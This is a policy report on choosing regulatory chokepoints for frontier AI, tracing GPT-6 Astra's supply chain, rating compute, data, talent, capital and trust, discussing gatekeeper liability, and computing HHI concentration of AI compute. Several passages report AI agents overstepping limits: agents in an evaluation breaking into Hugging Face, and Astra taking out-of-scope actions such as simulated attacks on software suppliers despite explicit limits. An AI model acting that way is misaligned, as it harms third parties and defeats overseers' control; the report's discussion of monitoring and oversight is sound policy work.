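# Choosing where to regulate frontier AI development: compute, talent, capital and public trust

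## How frontier AI is built and what it depends on

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. These models power ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They write software, answer scientific questions and operate a user's computer. The few companies that build them depend on others for chips, data centres, electricity and money. A government that wants to change how these companies behave can write rules for them directly or attach conditions to something they need, and in either case it has to know who supplies what.

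The word "frontier" is ambiguous, which causes some trouble in law. Toner and Fist, reporting on workshops that two Washington research centres held in 2023, found that it can mean models at or beyond the current cutting edge, or any model above some level of risk. Under the risk definition, a model would stay regulated long after better ones had overtaken it. Toner and Fist thought the cutting-edge definition more workable because the models it covers change as the field advances.

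### From a chip design to a public release

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is a good example because the company and outside observers have published a lot about how it was developed. A newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs these chips but has no factories, so TSMC makes them in Taiwan. TSMC prints the circuits using extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, builds. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes this supply chain as inelastic, meaning that the makers cannot quickly produce more when demand jumps. Nvidia claims that developers trained most of today's leading language models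 on its hardware. Google is the big exception, because it trains Gemini on processors it designs itself.

The finished chips go into a data centre. Astra's is in Abilene, Texas, the first site of Stargate, OpenAI's programme for securing computing capacity. Crusoe, a data-centre company, built the campus, as The Next Web reported in *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Oracle owns the chips. An OpenAI spokesperson, cited in Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI and Oracle to deploy 64,000 GB200 GPUs at Stargate Abilene*, said that Oracle was responsible for sourcing and operating the supercomputer, while OpenAI worked with it on design and delivery. According to Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who keeps public notes on the site, GE Vernova and Solar Turbines are each providing half the turbines for a 360.5-megawatt gas plant that supplies backup power.

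Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* that the eight buildings have a capital cost of $31.2 billion and a capacity of about 1.02 million H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is a unit of compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models) equal to the rated performance of one Nvidia H100, an older chip. Epoch bases these estimates on satellite images, regulatory filings and company statements. The estimate for the last two buildings is the least certain, because Oracle gave no date for them and Epoch inferred one from the pace of construction.

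The developer next trains the model, which starts as a very large set of numbers, called weights, with arbitrary values. The training software shows the model a passage of text, the model predicts what comes next, and the software adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct continuation more likely. After an enormous number of repetitions, the weights encode useful information. In a later phase, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The resulting weights are, for practical purposes, the model. They are stored as a file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model.

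OpenAI described the Astra run as its largest ever, with more than 100,000 GPUs (the type of chip that does most AI work), according to Axios in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote "100K+" in a post that also mentioned racks of 72 chips, and The Next Web noted that this could be read as 100,000 racks, or 7.2 million chips. Epoch's estimate rules out that reading, because the entire campus comes to about a million H100-equivalents and each Blackwell chip is equivalent to more than two H100s. Epoch assumes the first building holds about 50,000 of the chips, so 100,000 would fill two of the eight buildings, at a capital cost of roughly $7.8 billion.

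Testing overlaps with training. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's Astra model was not involved, but *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI afterwards paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it tightened isolation and monitoring. OpenAI later concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its safety policy, meaning the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

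Outside organizations did some of the testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) credits SecureBio with biology tests, Irregular with cybersecurity tests and Gray Swan with attempts to hijack the model through malicious instructions. Futurum, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, also names Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. In one of OpenAI's own tests, Astra never attacked targets outside its assignment. AISI, however, found that in a minority of cases Astra took out-of-scope actions, including simulated attacks on software suppliers, even when its instructions spelled out the limits.

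Developers decide how much access outside testers get. When OpenAI released an earlier model, GPT-5.5, AISI could not properly check the final version of the safeguards, as Transformer reported in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Outside testers probably also had little time with anything close to the finished GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives 6 August 2026 as the latest date for collecting training data, four weeks before release.

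OpenAI's staff used Astra before customers did. The company required new alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within its instructions, before anyone could use it internally. It then restricted use for a period before making Astra more widely available to staff as a coding agent. It encrypted the saved copies of the weights, and its monitoring system alerted people who could stop a task. These measures were OpenAI's own policy. A rule that takes effect only at public release would not have covered this stage, though a model with Astra's abilities could already have done damage from inside the company or in the hands of someone who stole it.

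OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced access first for a limited set of organisations, then for ChatGPT subscribers and for software developers, who could buy it from OpenAI or through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. Customers never receive the weights. They send a request to a data centre, which runs the model and sends back an answer. Running a trained model is called inference, and OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens (fragments of words) for input and $50 per million for output. Inference needs chips for as long as people use the model, so a developer's demand for compute continues after the training run. With an open-weight model, by contrast, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone with enough hardware can then run the model without asking the developer or its cloud provider.

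### Why developers rent their compute

OpenAI's best-known data centre, including its chips, therefore belongs to others. *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026) says that no single company could build at this scale alone, and that partners let OpenAI move faster, carry less construction risk and keep its options open as the technology changes. The costs support this explanation, although OpenAI has an interest in giving it while courting partners. One campus required $31.2 billion, and whoever owns the chips bears the loss when a better generation arrives.

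Anthropic, the developer of Claude, is in a similar position. It rents computing power from Amazon and Google, which have both invested in it, and sells Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Google can train models on its own machines because it is a hyperscaler, one of the largest data-centre owners. The other US hyperscalers are Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle.

Whether a developer rents or owns its computing matters to a regulator because a company that rents chips to OpenAI or Anthropic knows roughly how many the developer is using and can cut it off. No outside company is in that position when Google trains Gemini in its own data centers. Suppliers are also not always independent of the developers they serve. Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI in February 2026, according to The Next Web, so it earns money from OpenAI's growth as both a seller and a shareholder.

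### What goes into a model, and what pays for it

Sastry and colleagues list three technical inputs to AI, compute, data and algorithms, and add the people who put them together.

Developers measure the compute in a training run by its total FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives about 2×10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2 and 2×10²⁵ for GPT-4, a ten-thousandfold increase between models OpenAI released four years apart.

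The model learns from data. Astra's training set contained more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images and more than a million hours each of audio and video. OpenAI took some of this from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and collected some with its own web crawler. More came from business partners and from users' conversations, subject to those users' privacy settings. Earlier OpenAI models generated another part, and the company worked with experienced professionals to produce examples of office work. Because the data comes from so many sources, losing one would rarely stop a training run.

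Algorithms are the procedures that turn data and compute into a model, including its internal architecture. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the Transformer, the 2017 design underlying today's language models, whose inventors had about as much data and compute as earlier researchers. The advance came from the fourth input, talent, meaning the researchers and engineers who design the models, run the training and fix problems that arise. Anyone can copy an algorithm once they publish it, but the experience of running a training job across 100,000 chips is much harder to pass on in a paper.

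Capital buys all of these. Belfield expected frontier training runs to cost billions and then tens of billions of dollars, which would exclude universities, open-source groups and start-ups, and leave only the largest technology companies and their partner developers. The cost of Abilene two years later fits that forecast. Even with enough money, capacity takes time to build. In Epoch's timeline, sixteen months passed between clearing the land at Abilene and opening the first building.

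Public trust, a less well-defined input that nobody sells, is the willingness of customers, neighbours and politicians to let a developer keep operating. Customers can leave easily. In November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both priced their new flagship models at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to TecAdmin, so a business that stops trusting one can switch to the other without paying a higher rate. Neighbours matter because data centres need permits. OpenAI lists community support among a site's requirements, along with power, land and transmission lines, and in April 2026 it started a local donation programme with a gift to a school foundation in Wisconsin. Politicians can also withdraw their support. After the summer's security incidents, US lawmakers called for new controls on AI, and the office of Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California,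 has drawn attention to a proposed AI Kill Switch Act.

### Chokepoints, scarcity and reach

A chokepoint is an input or service that developers need, cannot easily replace, and obtain from few suppliers. Governments have long used chokepoints against the spread of nuclear weapons. A state that wants to enrich uranium in centrifuges needs special steels, vacuum pumps and devices that control the motors' electrical frequency, and a limited number of firms can make them well enough. The exporting countries therefore formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed to license sales of these "dual-use" goods, which also have ordinary industrial uses. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each dual-use item on the group's list, and notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three.

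Chips look like an even better chokepoint than centrifuge parts, but the number of suppliers doesn't show whether a particular regulator can use that chokepoint. An input is scarce if a developer has few alternatives when a supplier refuses to provide it. A regulator has reach if it has legal authority over the supplier, can see what the supplier provides, and can stop it. ASML's machines are about as scarce as an input can be, but a regulator in Brazil can do almost nothing to exploit that. Experienced researchers are also scarce, but they can resign or emigrate and take their knowledge with them. The European Union clearly has reach over training data, because it made OpenAI describe its data in public, but OpenAI draws on so many sources that withholding one would give the EU little influence over the company.

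Compute comes closest of all the inputs to being both scarce and within regulators' reach. Sastry and colleagues argue that regulators can detect, withhold and count it, and that few firms produce it. But Toner and Fist warned that heavy rules on clusters of advanced chips would give developers a reason to train on scattered or older chips, which would be much harder to track, though they were unsure how feasible such training would be. Belfield concedes that his proposals would be much less effective if training across many separate sites became practical. The size of the Astra run suggests that OpenAI, at least, still saw good reason in 2026 to concentrate its chips in one place.

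### The main developers and the governments that can reach them

Four American companies release most of the prominent proprietary models. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an article in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, counts 44 major models from them between January and mid-November 2026: 14 from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and 7 from Meta. The tally includes small, cheap models, so it measures activity better than leadership. Elon Musk's xAI also trains very large models in the US. In China, the main developers include DeepSeek and Alibaba, which launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November.

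No government has authority over every stage of a model's production. The governments with the most direct authority over each of Astra's suppliers are roughly as follows.

| Stage | Supplier | Government with most direct authority |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Chip design | Nvidia | United States |
| Data centre | Crusoe, Oracle | United States; Texas for building and air permits |
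| Training, testing and internal use | OpenAI | United States |
| Sale in Europe | OpenAI Ireland | European Union |

The United States has by far the most reach, because the developer, the chip designer and the data centre are all on its territory. It also claims authority over many foreign-made chips and chip-making machines that contain or rely on American technology, which gives it influence over the suppliers in the Dutch and Taiwanese rows. China has comparable authority over its own developers but very little over Astra. The EU's power comes from its market. On 2 September, the day before Astra went on sale there, OpenAI's Irish subsidiary completed the summary of the model's training data that the EU's AI Act requires. Britain has less to bargain with, and AISI tests American models before release because the companies let it.

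## Stating the aim and testing a candidate chokepoint

An American regulator hoping to influence GPT-6 Astra could approach Nvidia, Oracle or OpenAI itself. To choose among them, it needs a more precise aim than "make AI safer", which doesn't specify who should do what differently. Two sufficiently precise aims are "developers must tell the government before they start a frontier training run" and "no developer may use a new model internally until an outside auditor has checked its safeguards". To learn about training runs, the regulator needs someone who can see them, which might be the company renting out the chips. To delay internal use, it needs power over the developer after training has finished. A threat to withhold training chips may come too late for that, although the developer will still need some chips to run the model.

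### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues describe three capacities a government might want. Visibility is the ability to understand who is developing and using advanced AI, and how. Allocation is the ability to influence which systems get built, when, and by whom. Enforcement is the ability to respond when someone breaks a law or a norm.

A regulator who only wants visibility can work with a supplier that has information but cannot refuse anyone. The paper's suggestions include an international registry of AI chips and reports from developers and cloud companies on large training runs. Some visibility requires no cooperation, as Epoch's outside estimate of Abilene's capacity showed.

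Allocation requires control over supply. A government can block chip sales to a rival country, or it can pay for computing time for universities and for researchers working on defences. It has to know who gets the chips, but it may not care much what each recipient trains.

Enforcement is the most demanding, because the regulator must discover a violation and penalize the firm responsible. Some of the paper's ideas for enforcing rules through hardware are speculative, such as physically limiting how many chips can work together or requiring several parties to approve a risky training run. The paper's authors disagree about which of their ideas, if any, would be desirable.

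The categories overlap. For example, a government that cuts off a developer's chips as punishment is using allocation to enforce a rule. It still helps to decide which capacity the aim requires, because a government with a chip registry could know where every advanced chip is without stopping anybody from misusing one.

### Trigger, bound party and lever

"Regulating through compute" can mean several things. Compute might be the trigger, the measurable fact that brings a firm or model under a rule. A compute supplier might be the bound party, the one the rule obliges to act. Or access to compute might be the lever, the thing a regulator can grant, withhold or penalise to secure compliance.

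One rule can use different inputs for its trigger, the party it binds and its lever. Suppose a government wants frontier developers to undergo outside safety audits. It applies the rule to any developer that spends more than $5 billion a year on AI, so the trigger is capital. It requires cloud companies to see proof of an audit before they rent that developer more chips, so the bound party is a supplier of compute. It then publishes a list of compliant cloud companies for banks and hospitals to consult when they choose a provider, so the lever is public trust.

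Any of the three could fail even if the other two worked. A developer might move its spending into a subsidiary to stay under $5 billion. Google runs its own cloud, so no outside cloud company would ask it for proof. Banks might ignore the list.

Executive Order 14110, in force in the United States from October 2023 to January 2025, used a compute trigger to require information about AI development. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Developers had to notify the government of such a training run and share safety test results, and cloud companies had to report large jobs for foreign customers. As Sastry and colleagues note, a government can use training compute to decide which models a rule covers without using chips to enforce it.

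### Rating the inputs

The paper's case for compute rests partly on its importance to frontier models and partly on four properties that make it practical to govern.

Detectability is how easily a regulator can find out who has the input. In 2023 Amazon announced a cluster of 20,000 H100s that would draw more than 25 megawatts before counting cooling and networking, and power use on that scale is hard to hide. A regulator would find it harder to tell what the chips are used for, because most data centres also run work unrelated to AI.

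Excludability is how reliably someone can keep a user from getting the input. A chip that is busy with one customer's work is unavailable to another, and its owner can disconnect anyone. Algorithms are much harder to withhold. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed.

Quantifiability is how well regulators can measure the input. They can count chips and look up their speed and memory. Researchers are harder to measure, since citation counts vary by field and favour older scientists.

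Supply-chain concentration is the degree to which a few suppliers dominate.

Sastry and colleagues rated compute, data, algorithms and talent on these properties, but not capital or public trust, so the ratings in the last two rows are original to this report.

| Input | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply-chain concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
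| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Capital (own rating) | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Public trust (own rating) | Medium | Low | Low | Low |

Capital gets High for quantifiability because money comes in standard units and accountants already count it. It gets Medium for detectability because large investments usually become news, but a company's accounts rarely show what one model cost. Excludability is Medium because a government can bar a particular investor or sanction a firm, but can't easily keep a popular developer from all the world's money. Concentration is also Medium, since many people have money to invest but few can match Nvidia's stake in OpenAI.

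Public trust shows up in opinion polls, cancelled subscriptions and objections at planning meetings, so its detectability is Medium. The other three ratings are Low because no official can order the public to stop trusting a company, poll results vary with the wording of the questions, and trust is spread across millions of people.

The paper's ratings are judgements too, and its authors admit that concentrating on deep learning, a compute-hungry kind of AI, biases them towards finding compute important. The ratings are most useful when each is matched to a part of the rule. A trigger has to be detectable and quantifiable, which favours compute and capital. If the lever is a threat to withhold something, excludability matters most. Concentration means a regulator has fewer bound parties to deal with. Public trust would not work as a trigger, but it can be a lever, because a regulator can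 publish facts that change people's minds.

### Substitutes, bystanders and the law

*Governance Targets*, from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, uses a different set of tests. It asks whether a target is measurable, controllable and "meaningful", which means that it affects what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are. Data is clearly meaningful because it shapes what a model learns, but CeSIA considers it hard to measure and control. Compute does well on both sets of tests, but a regulator who chose it could still go wrong for reasons that neither set fully covers.

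One problem with a candidate chokepoint is that users may find a substitute. Even if a market is concentrated before the regulator acts, firms start looking for alternatives afterwards. OpenAI's customers can easily switch to Anthropic, but a developer that loses its data centre will find it much harder to replace. In 2024, according to Sastry and colleagues, even companies with multibillion-dollar budgets waited months or years for large orders of compute. Restricting compute is therefore a strong option for a regulator who needs compliance this year. It is less certain to work over a decade, because a country or company that is cut off has time to build its own supply.

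The intervention may also harm other people. Shutting a data centre to stop one training run would cut off every other customer in the building, and Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale and non-AI computing from any controls. They also report the objection that licences for large-scale compute would keep out new competitors and encourage regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. CeSIA adds that academic researchers already struggle to get enough compute, and that further barriers could reduce independent scrutiny of frontier models, which would undermine a rule meant to increase scrutiny.

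Finally, the law may not permit the intervention, even where the regulator has authority over the supplier. Privacy and freedom of association limit what a democratic government can do about talent, although it can still fund education and grant or refuse visas. Regulating compute also faces a legal obstacle in the US. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, describes a presidential order of June 2026 that set up a voluntary framework for developers to share models with federal evaluators. The order forbids interpreting it as authorising mandatory licensing or approval before release. An agency that wanted to make access to chips conditional on such approval would need authority from elsewhere, most obviously an act of Congress.

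### Making a third party the gatekeeper

In the audit example, the requirement applied to a cloud company, though the government was mainly concerned about the developer. Lawyers call a third party in this position a gatekeeper. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) uses "gatekeeper liability" to mean penalties on private parties who could disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. The usual examples are accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud.

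Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, lists Kraakman's four conditions for using this kind of liability. In slightly simpler words, they are:

1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties cannot deter it.
2. Private gatekeepers have too little incentive of their own to prevent it.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the market offers.
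4. The law can induce the gatekeeper to detect it at a reasonable cost.

The first condition is easy to forget when a convenient chokepoint is available. Regulators can identify and reach OpenAI directly, so if a fine would make it obey a rule, they don't need to involve Oracle. Tuch (2017) argues in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* that gatekeeper liability in general is difficult, perhaps impossible, to justify to a sceptical policymaker, because its supporters must show that adding it deters wrongdoing more cheaply than penalising the people and firms responsible. For frontier AI, the case for gatekeeper liability is strongest where the harm could exceed what a developer could pay for, since a fine the company can't pay adds little deterrence.

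File-sharing software shows how the third condition can fail. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, a company whose software people used to share copyrighted music and films. Zittrain argues that the ruling had no practical effect on the spread of such software, because the newest programs no longer needed a central service that anyone could shut down. The words "and will" also matter, because gatekeepers often depend financially on the clients they are supposed to watch, as Tuch notes. Nvidia is both OpenAI's supplier and its shareholder, so it would have two reasons to overlook misconduct.

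Badly written liability rules can even discourage a gatekeeper from screening. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a defamatory message as if it were a publisher, because it screened what its users posted. CompuServe had escaped liability four years earlier because another court believed, wrongly, that it couldn't screen its material beforehand. Together the rulings gave online services a reason to stop screening, and the Prodigy court acknowledged that the company might do so. Congress later overrode the decision.

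Two legal scholars, Gadinis and Mangels, have proposed one way around this: require gatekeepers to report their suspicions to a regulator, and protect them from liability if they do. Tuch supports the idea but thinks the protection would be hard to draft. Broad protection would give gatekeepers little reason to keep investigating after they file a report, while narrow protection would leave them with all their old duties plus a new one.

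Kraakman also separated gatekeepers by how much they do. Whistleblowers report misconduct, bouncers refuse to deal with people who fail a simple check, and chaperones supervise a client over a long relationship. A chip seller that turned away buyers on a government list would be a bouncer, a role that costs little and requires little judgement. An auditor based in a developer's offices would be a chaperone. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that cloud companies keep records, verify what customers are doing and act against violations, which combines all three roles.

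Regulators in other industries already require firms to write contracts that let the firms inspect their business partners and punish those caught breaking the rules. According to *The New Gatekeepers*, this is a promising tool for agencies short of money and staff, but a poorly designed version would give private companies a lot of unaccountable power.

### The objection that no country can stop development

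Koonin, a former US under secretary for science now at the Hoover Institution, doubts that any chokepoint can do what its supporters want. He argues that no single government can decide what capabilities exist, because the methods for building capable AI are published, the chips are on sale, and developers are at work in dozens of countries. Unlike uranium enrichment, training has no distinctive signature. From the outside, training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented machines looks just like running a weather forecast. A government also lacks the leverage over an AI company that it has over a bank, which needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI company that disliked its supervisors could move abroad or publish its weights.

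Parts of this argument fit small models much better than frontier ones. Koonin suggests that a bedroom can now be a laboratory, but nobody could have trained Astra in a bedroom. He is right, as Sastry and colleagues concede, that satellite images can't distinguish training from other work, but that is a reason to get reports from the people who run the data centre. Moving abroad would be slow. An AI company may not need a charter, but it needs chips, and the US claims authority over many chips made abroad. Publishing the weights would be quick and irreversible, but OpenAI would be giving away the product it sells.

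The objection is much stronger against an aim such as stopping anyone in the world from building a model as capable as Astra. An American rule doesn't bind DeepSeek or Alibaba, and Koonin warns that slowing only Western developers would give the lead to less accountable ones. He expects countries to comply with an international agreement while it requires little sacrifice and to defect when it requires a lot, and by that reasoning a short audit is more likely to work than a long pause.

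Koonin is less opposed to domestic regulation than he first appears. He wants frontier developers in the US to document their models' capabilities, safety evaluations and incidents, and to give a government body confidential access. He also sees merit in examiners who could require a developer to fix problems before they became a crisis. These measures would provide visibility and enforcement over development, but he rejects the belief that they amount to global control.

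### The objection that the law should govern uses

Governments regulate most industries through rules about products and how people use them. They can ban the sale of unsafe goods or make manufacturers pay for injuries, and they rarely need to supervise the research. People who want AI law to work the same way can point out that such rules are already appearing. Koonin cites the EU's AI Act and American state laws as workable ways to govern AI in areas such as hiring, lending and medical diagnosis.

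Sastry and colleagues agree that governments will regulate uses, but give two reasons that won't be enough for the most severe risks. The first is that regulators can't find every use. They rate a trained model High for supply-chain concentration, because few companies can produce one, and Low for detectability, because a copy needs relatively little compute to run. Once someone has published or stolen the weights, a regulator would have to watch an enormous number of people.

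The other reason is that a model can do great damage without being in wide or obviously sensitive use. One person could ask it to design a pathogen and then share the design. A developer's staff could run it before release, giving it access to private code and perhaps to its own weights. This last possibility was mostly hypothetical when the paper appeared in 2024. The Hugging Face break-in then happened during an evaluation, with no customer involved. A supporter of use-based law could fairly reply that running an evaluation is a use and that breaking into computers is already illegal, but a penalty after the break-in wouldn't have required OpenAI to isolate its agents beforehand.

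Rules about use are better for many ordinary harms. A training-compute threshold does not help an official trying to stop discriminatory hiring, because a small model can discriminate as badly as a large one and the employer is easy to find. Small specialised models are hard to regulate under either approach. CeSIA warns that a biology model could be dangerous while using far less compute than the usual thresholds, and its users may be as hard to trace as those of any other model. Sastry and colleagues would reserve compute controls for risks serious enough to justify acting before any harm occurs.

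## Measuring how concentrated each input is

Sastry and colleagues rated supply-chain concentration High for compute and Low for data. A regulator can use competition economists' numerical measures of concentration to check such a rating or to find out how many companies it would have to deal with. These measures are easy to calculate, but it is hard to decide which companies belong in the market and whether to count the chips they own, the chips they use, or something else.

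### The concentration ratio and the HHI

The concentration ratio is the combined share of the largest few firms. If s₁ is the largest firm's share of the market in per cent, s₂ the next firm's, and so on, the ratio for the top five is:

CR5 = s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅

This is simple to explain, but it leaves out how the five firms divide their share. A market of five equal firms has a CR5 of 100%, and so does a market where one firm has 96% and four others have 1% each. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) deals with this by squaring every firm's share before adding:

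HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here n is the number of firms in the market. Five equal firms score 5 × 20² = 2,000, while the lopsided market scores 96² + 4 × 1² = 9,220. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of very many tiny firms scores close to zero. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score, so a market at 2,500 is as concentrated as one with four equal firms.

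The US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission, which review mergers, call a market highly concentrated in their 2023 guidelines if its HHI is above 1,800. They presume that a merger between competitors is illegal if it would raise the HHI by more than 100 points and leave it above that threshold. The 2010 guidelines were more lenient, with thresholds of 2,500 for the HHI and 200 points for the increase (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

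The 1,800 threshold is still in effect. Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman of the FTC under President Trump, confirmed in February 2025 that the 2023 guidelines remained in force. He said that rewriting them is slow and expensive, and that constant turnover damages the agencies' credibility. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a review of the third quarter of 2026, still cites them as current. The agencies chose the threshold to help them judge mergers. It has no legal meaning for someone choosing where to regulate AI, but it is useful here as a familiar point of comparison.

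### Five developers treated as the whole market

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and inference. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are the frontier AI divisions of Google and Meta, and SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which SpaceX has bought. The last two columns of the table assume that only these five developers use AI chips.

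| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% | 101 |
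| Total | 6,127,000 | | 100% | 2,219 |

An HHI of 2,219 corresponds to about four and a half firms of equal size. It is well above 1,800, so this market is highly concentrated by the 2023 standard, though it would not have been by the 2010 standard.

The result means less than it seems to, because five firms can't score below 2,000 however evenly they divide the market. Defining the market as five developers therefore guarantees that it counts as highly concentrated, whatever each developer's share of the chips. Six equal firms would score 1,667, which is below the threshold for high concentration.

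For the same reason, the uncertainty in Epoch's estimates can't change the conclusion. The HHI is about 2,061 if the developers are as equal as the five intervals allow, and about 2,808 if DeepMind is at the top of its interval and the other four are at the bottom of theirs. Both cases are unlikely because several estimates would have to be wrong in a particular pattern at once.

Some of the estimates are much firmer than others. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this to H100-equivalents using the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gave 1.64 million, close to the 1.74 million in the table. SpaceXAI's interval is narrow because most of its chips are in two well-studied data centres in Memphis. The main source for Anthropic is a memo OpenAI wrote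 for its own investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allows for more error in this estimate because OpenAI could be biased. For DeepMind and Meta, outsiders have to guess how the parent company divides its chips between frontier AI and everything else, so the finding that OpenAI narrowly leads DeepMind could easily be wrong.

The HHI also depends on what counts as OpenAI's compute. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on chips that OpenAI doesn't pay for and probably can't redirect to research. Epoch leaves these chips out, though it includes the equivalent chips for Anthropic because Anthropic pays for them. Epoch says the excluded chips might equal up to about 25% of OpenAI's own fleet, and adding that many would raise the five-firm HHI from 2,219 to about 2,331. A regulator who wants to know who could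 start a large training run should probably exclude them, while one who wants to know how widely OpenAI's models are running should count them.

### The same developers in the world market

Frontier labs were using less than half of all AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Some of those chips were still in transit or not yet installed. About 16 million were operating if chips start work one quarter after their sale, or about 12 million if the delay is two quarters.

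The right delay is unclear. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it was installing some chips within weeks. But Nvidia often records a sale when a server manufacturer receives the chips, which may then take a while to reach a cloud company.

The next table shows how many points the five developers contribute to a worldwide HHI under each total. The low column uses the bottom of all five developers' intervals, and the high column uses the top.

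| World total (H100-equivalents) | Combined share, medians | HHI points, medians | HHI points, all low | HHI points, all high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 51% | 579 | 275 | 1,208 |
| 16 million | 38% | 325 | 155 | 679 |
| 20 million (all chips sold) | 31% | 208 | 99 | 435 |

With a total of 16 million, the same chips that gave an HHI of 2,219 contribute only 325 points. The drop is steep because the HHI squares each developer's share. Each share falls to 38% of its earlier value, so its square falls to less than 15% of its earlier value.

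The 325 points leave out the other users of AI chips, and nobody has a full list of them. Even if every remaining chip belonged to users as big as OpenAI, the index would be just under 1,000 with 16 million chips operating, and under 1,300 with 12 million. On the median estimates, the worldwide market for using AI chips is therefore not highly concentrated unless Epoch has missed a user larger than OpenAI.

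Which total to use depends on the regulator's aim. Epoch suggests that the users of the remaining compute probably include smaller language-model developers, companies running open-weight models, and systems that choose which advertisements and posts people see. An official who wants to supervise the training of models like GPT-6 Astra can mostly ignore these and measure concentration among the five developers, perhaps with a few additions. If the concern is that anyone might misuse a small model, the official needs the worldwide total, of which the five developers account for less than half.

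The market's boundary can also move. In merger cases, antitrust agencies draw it by asking what customers would switch to if a supplier raised its prices. Chips used to recommend posts on Instagram can train a language model instead, and Epoch thinks Meta may have shifted a lot of its compute to such training in late 2025. Chips outside the frontier market today could therefore enter it, at least for companies that already own them.

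These figures will all be out of date fairly soon. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled. In a deliberately naive illustration, Epoch supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute and that both trends continue. Their combined share would then double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. If the two companies had equal shares, they would contribute 200 points at the start and 3,200 at the end, passing 1,800 on their own after a little less than four years. Epoch doubts that this growth can last without enormous changes in the economy, since spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Even so, a regulator relying on a concentration figure should recalculate it every year.

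### Use compared with ownership

OpenAI was probably the largest user of compute at the end of 2025, but it owned very little. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented chips to the cloud company rather than the developer, so its ranking is very different from a ranking by use. The five American hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. An earlier release had put them at about two-thirds, up from around 60%. The share rose in both versions, but the revision was about half as large as the rise, so small quarterly changes don't mean much.

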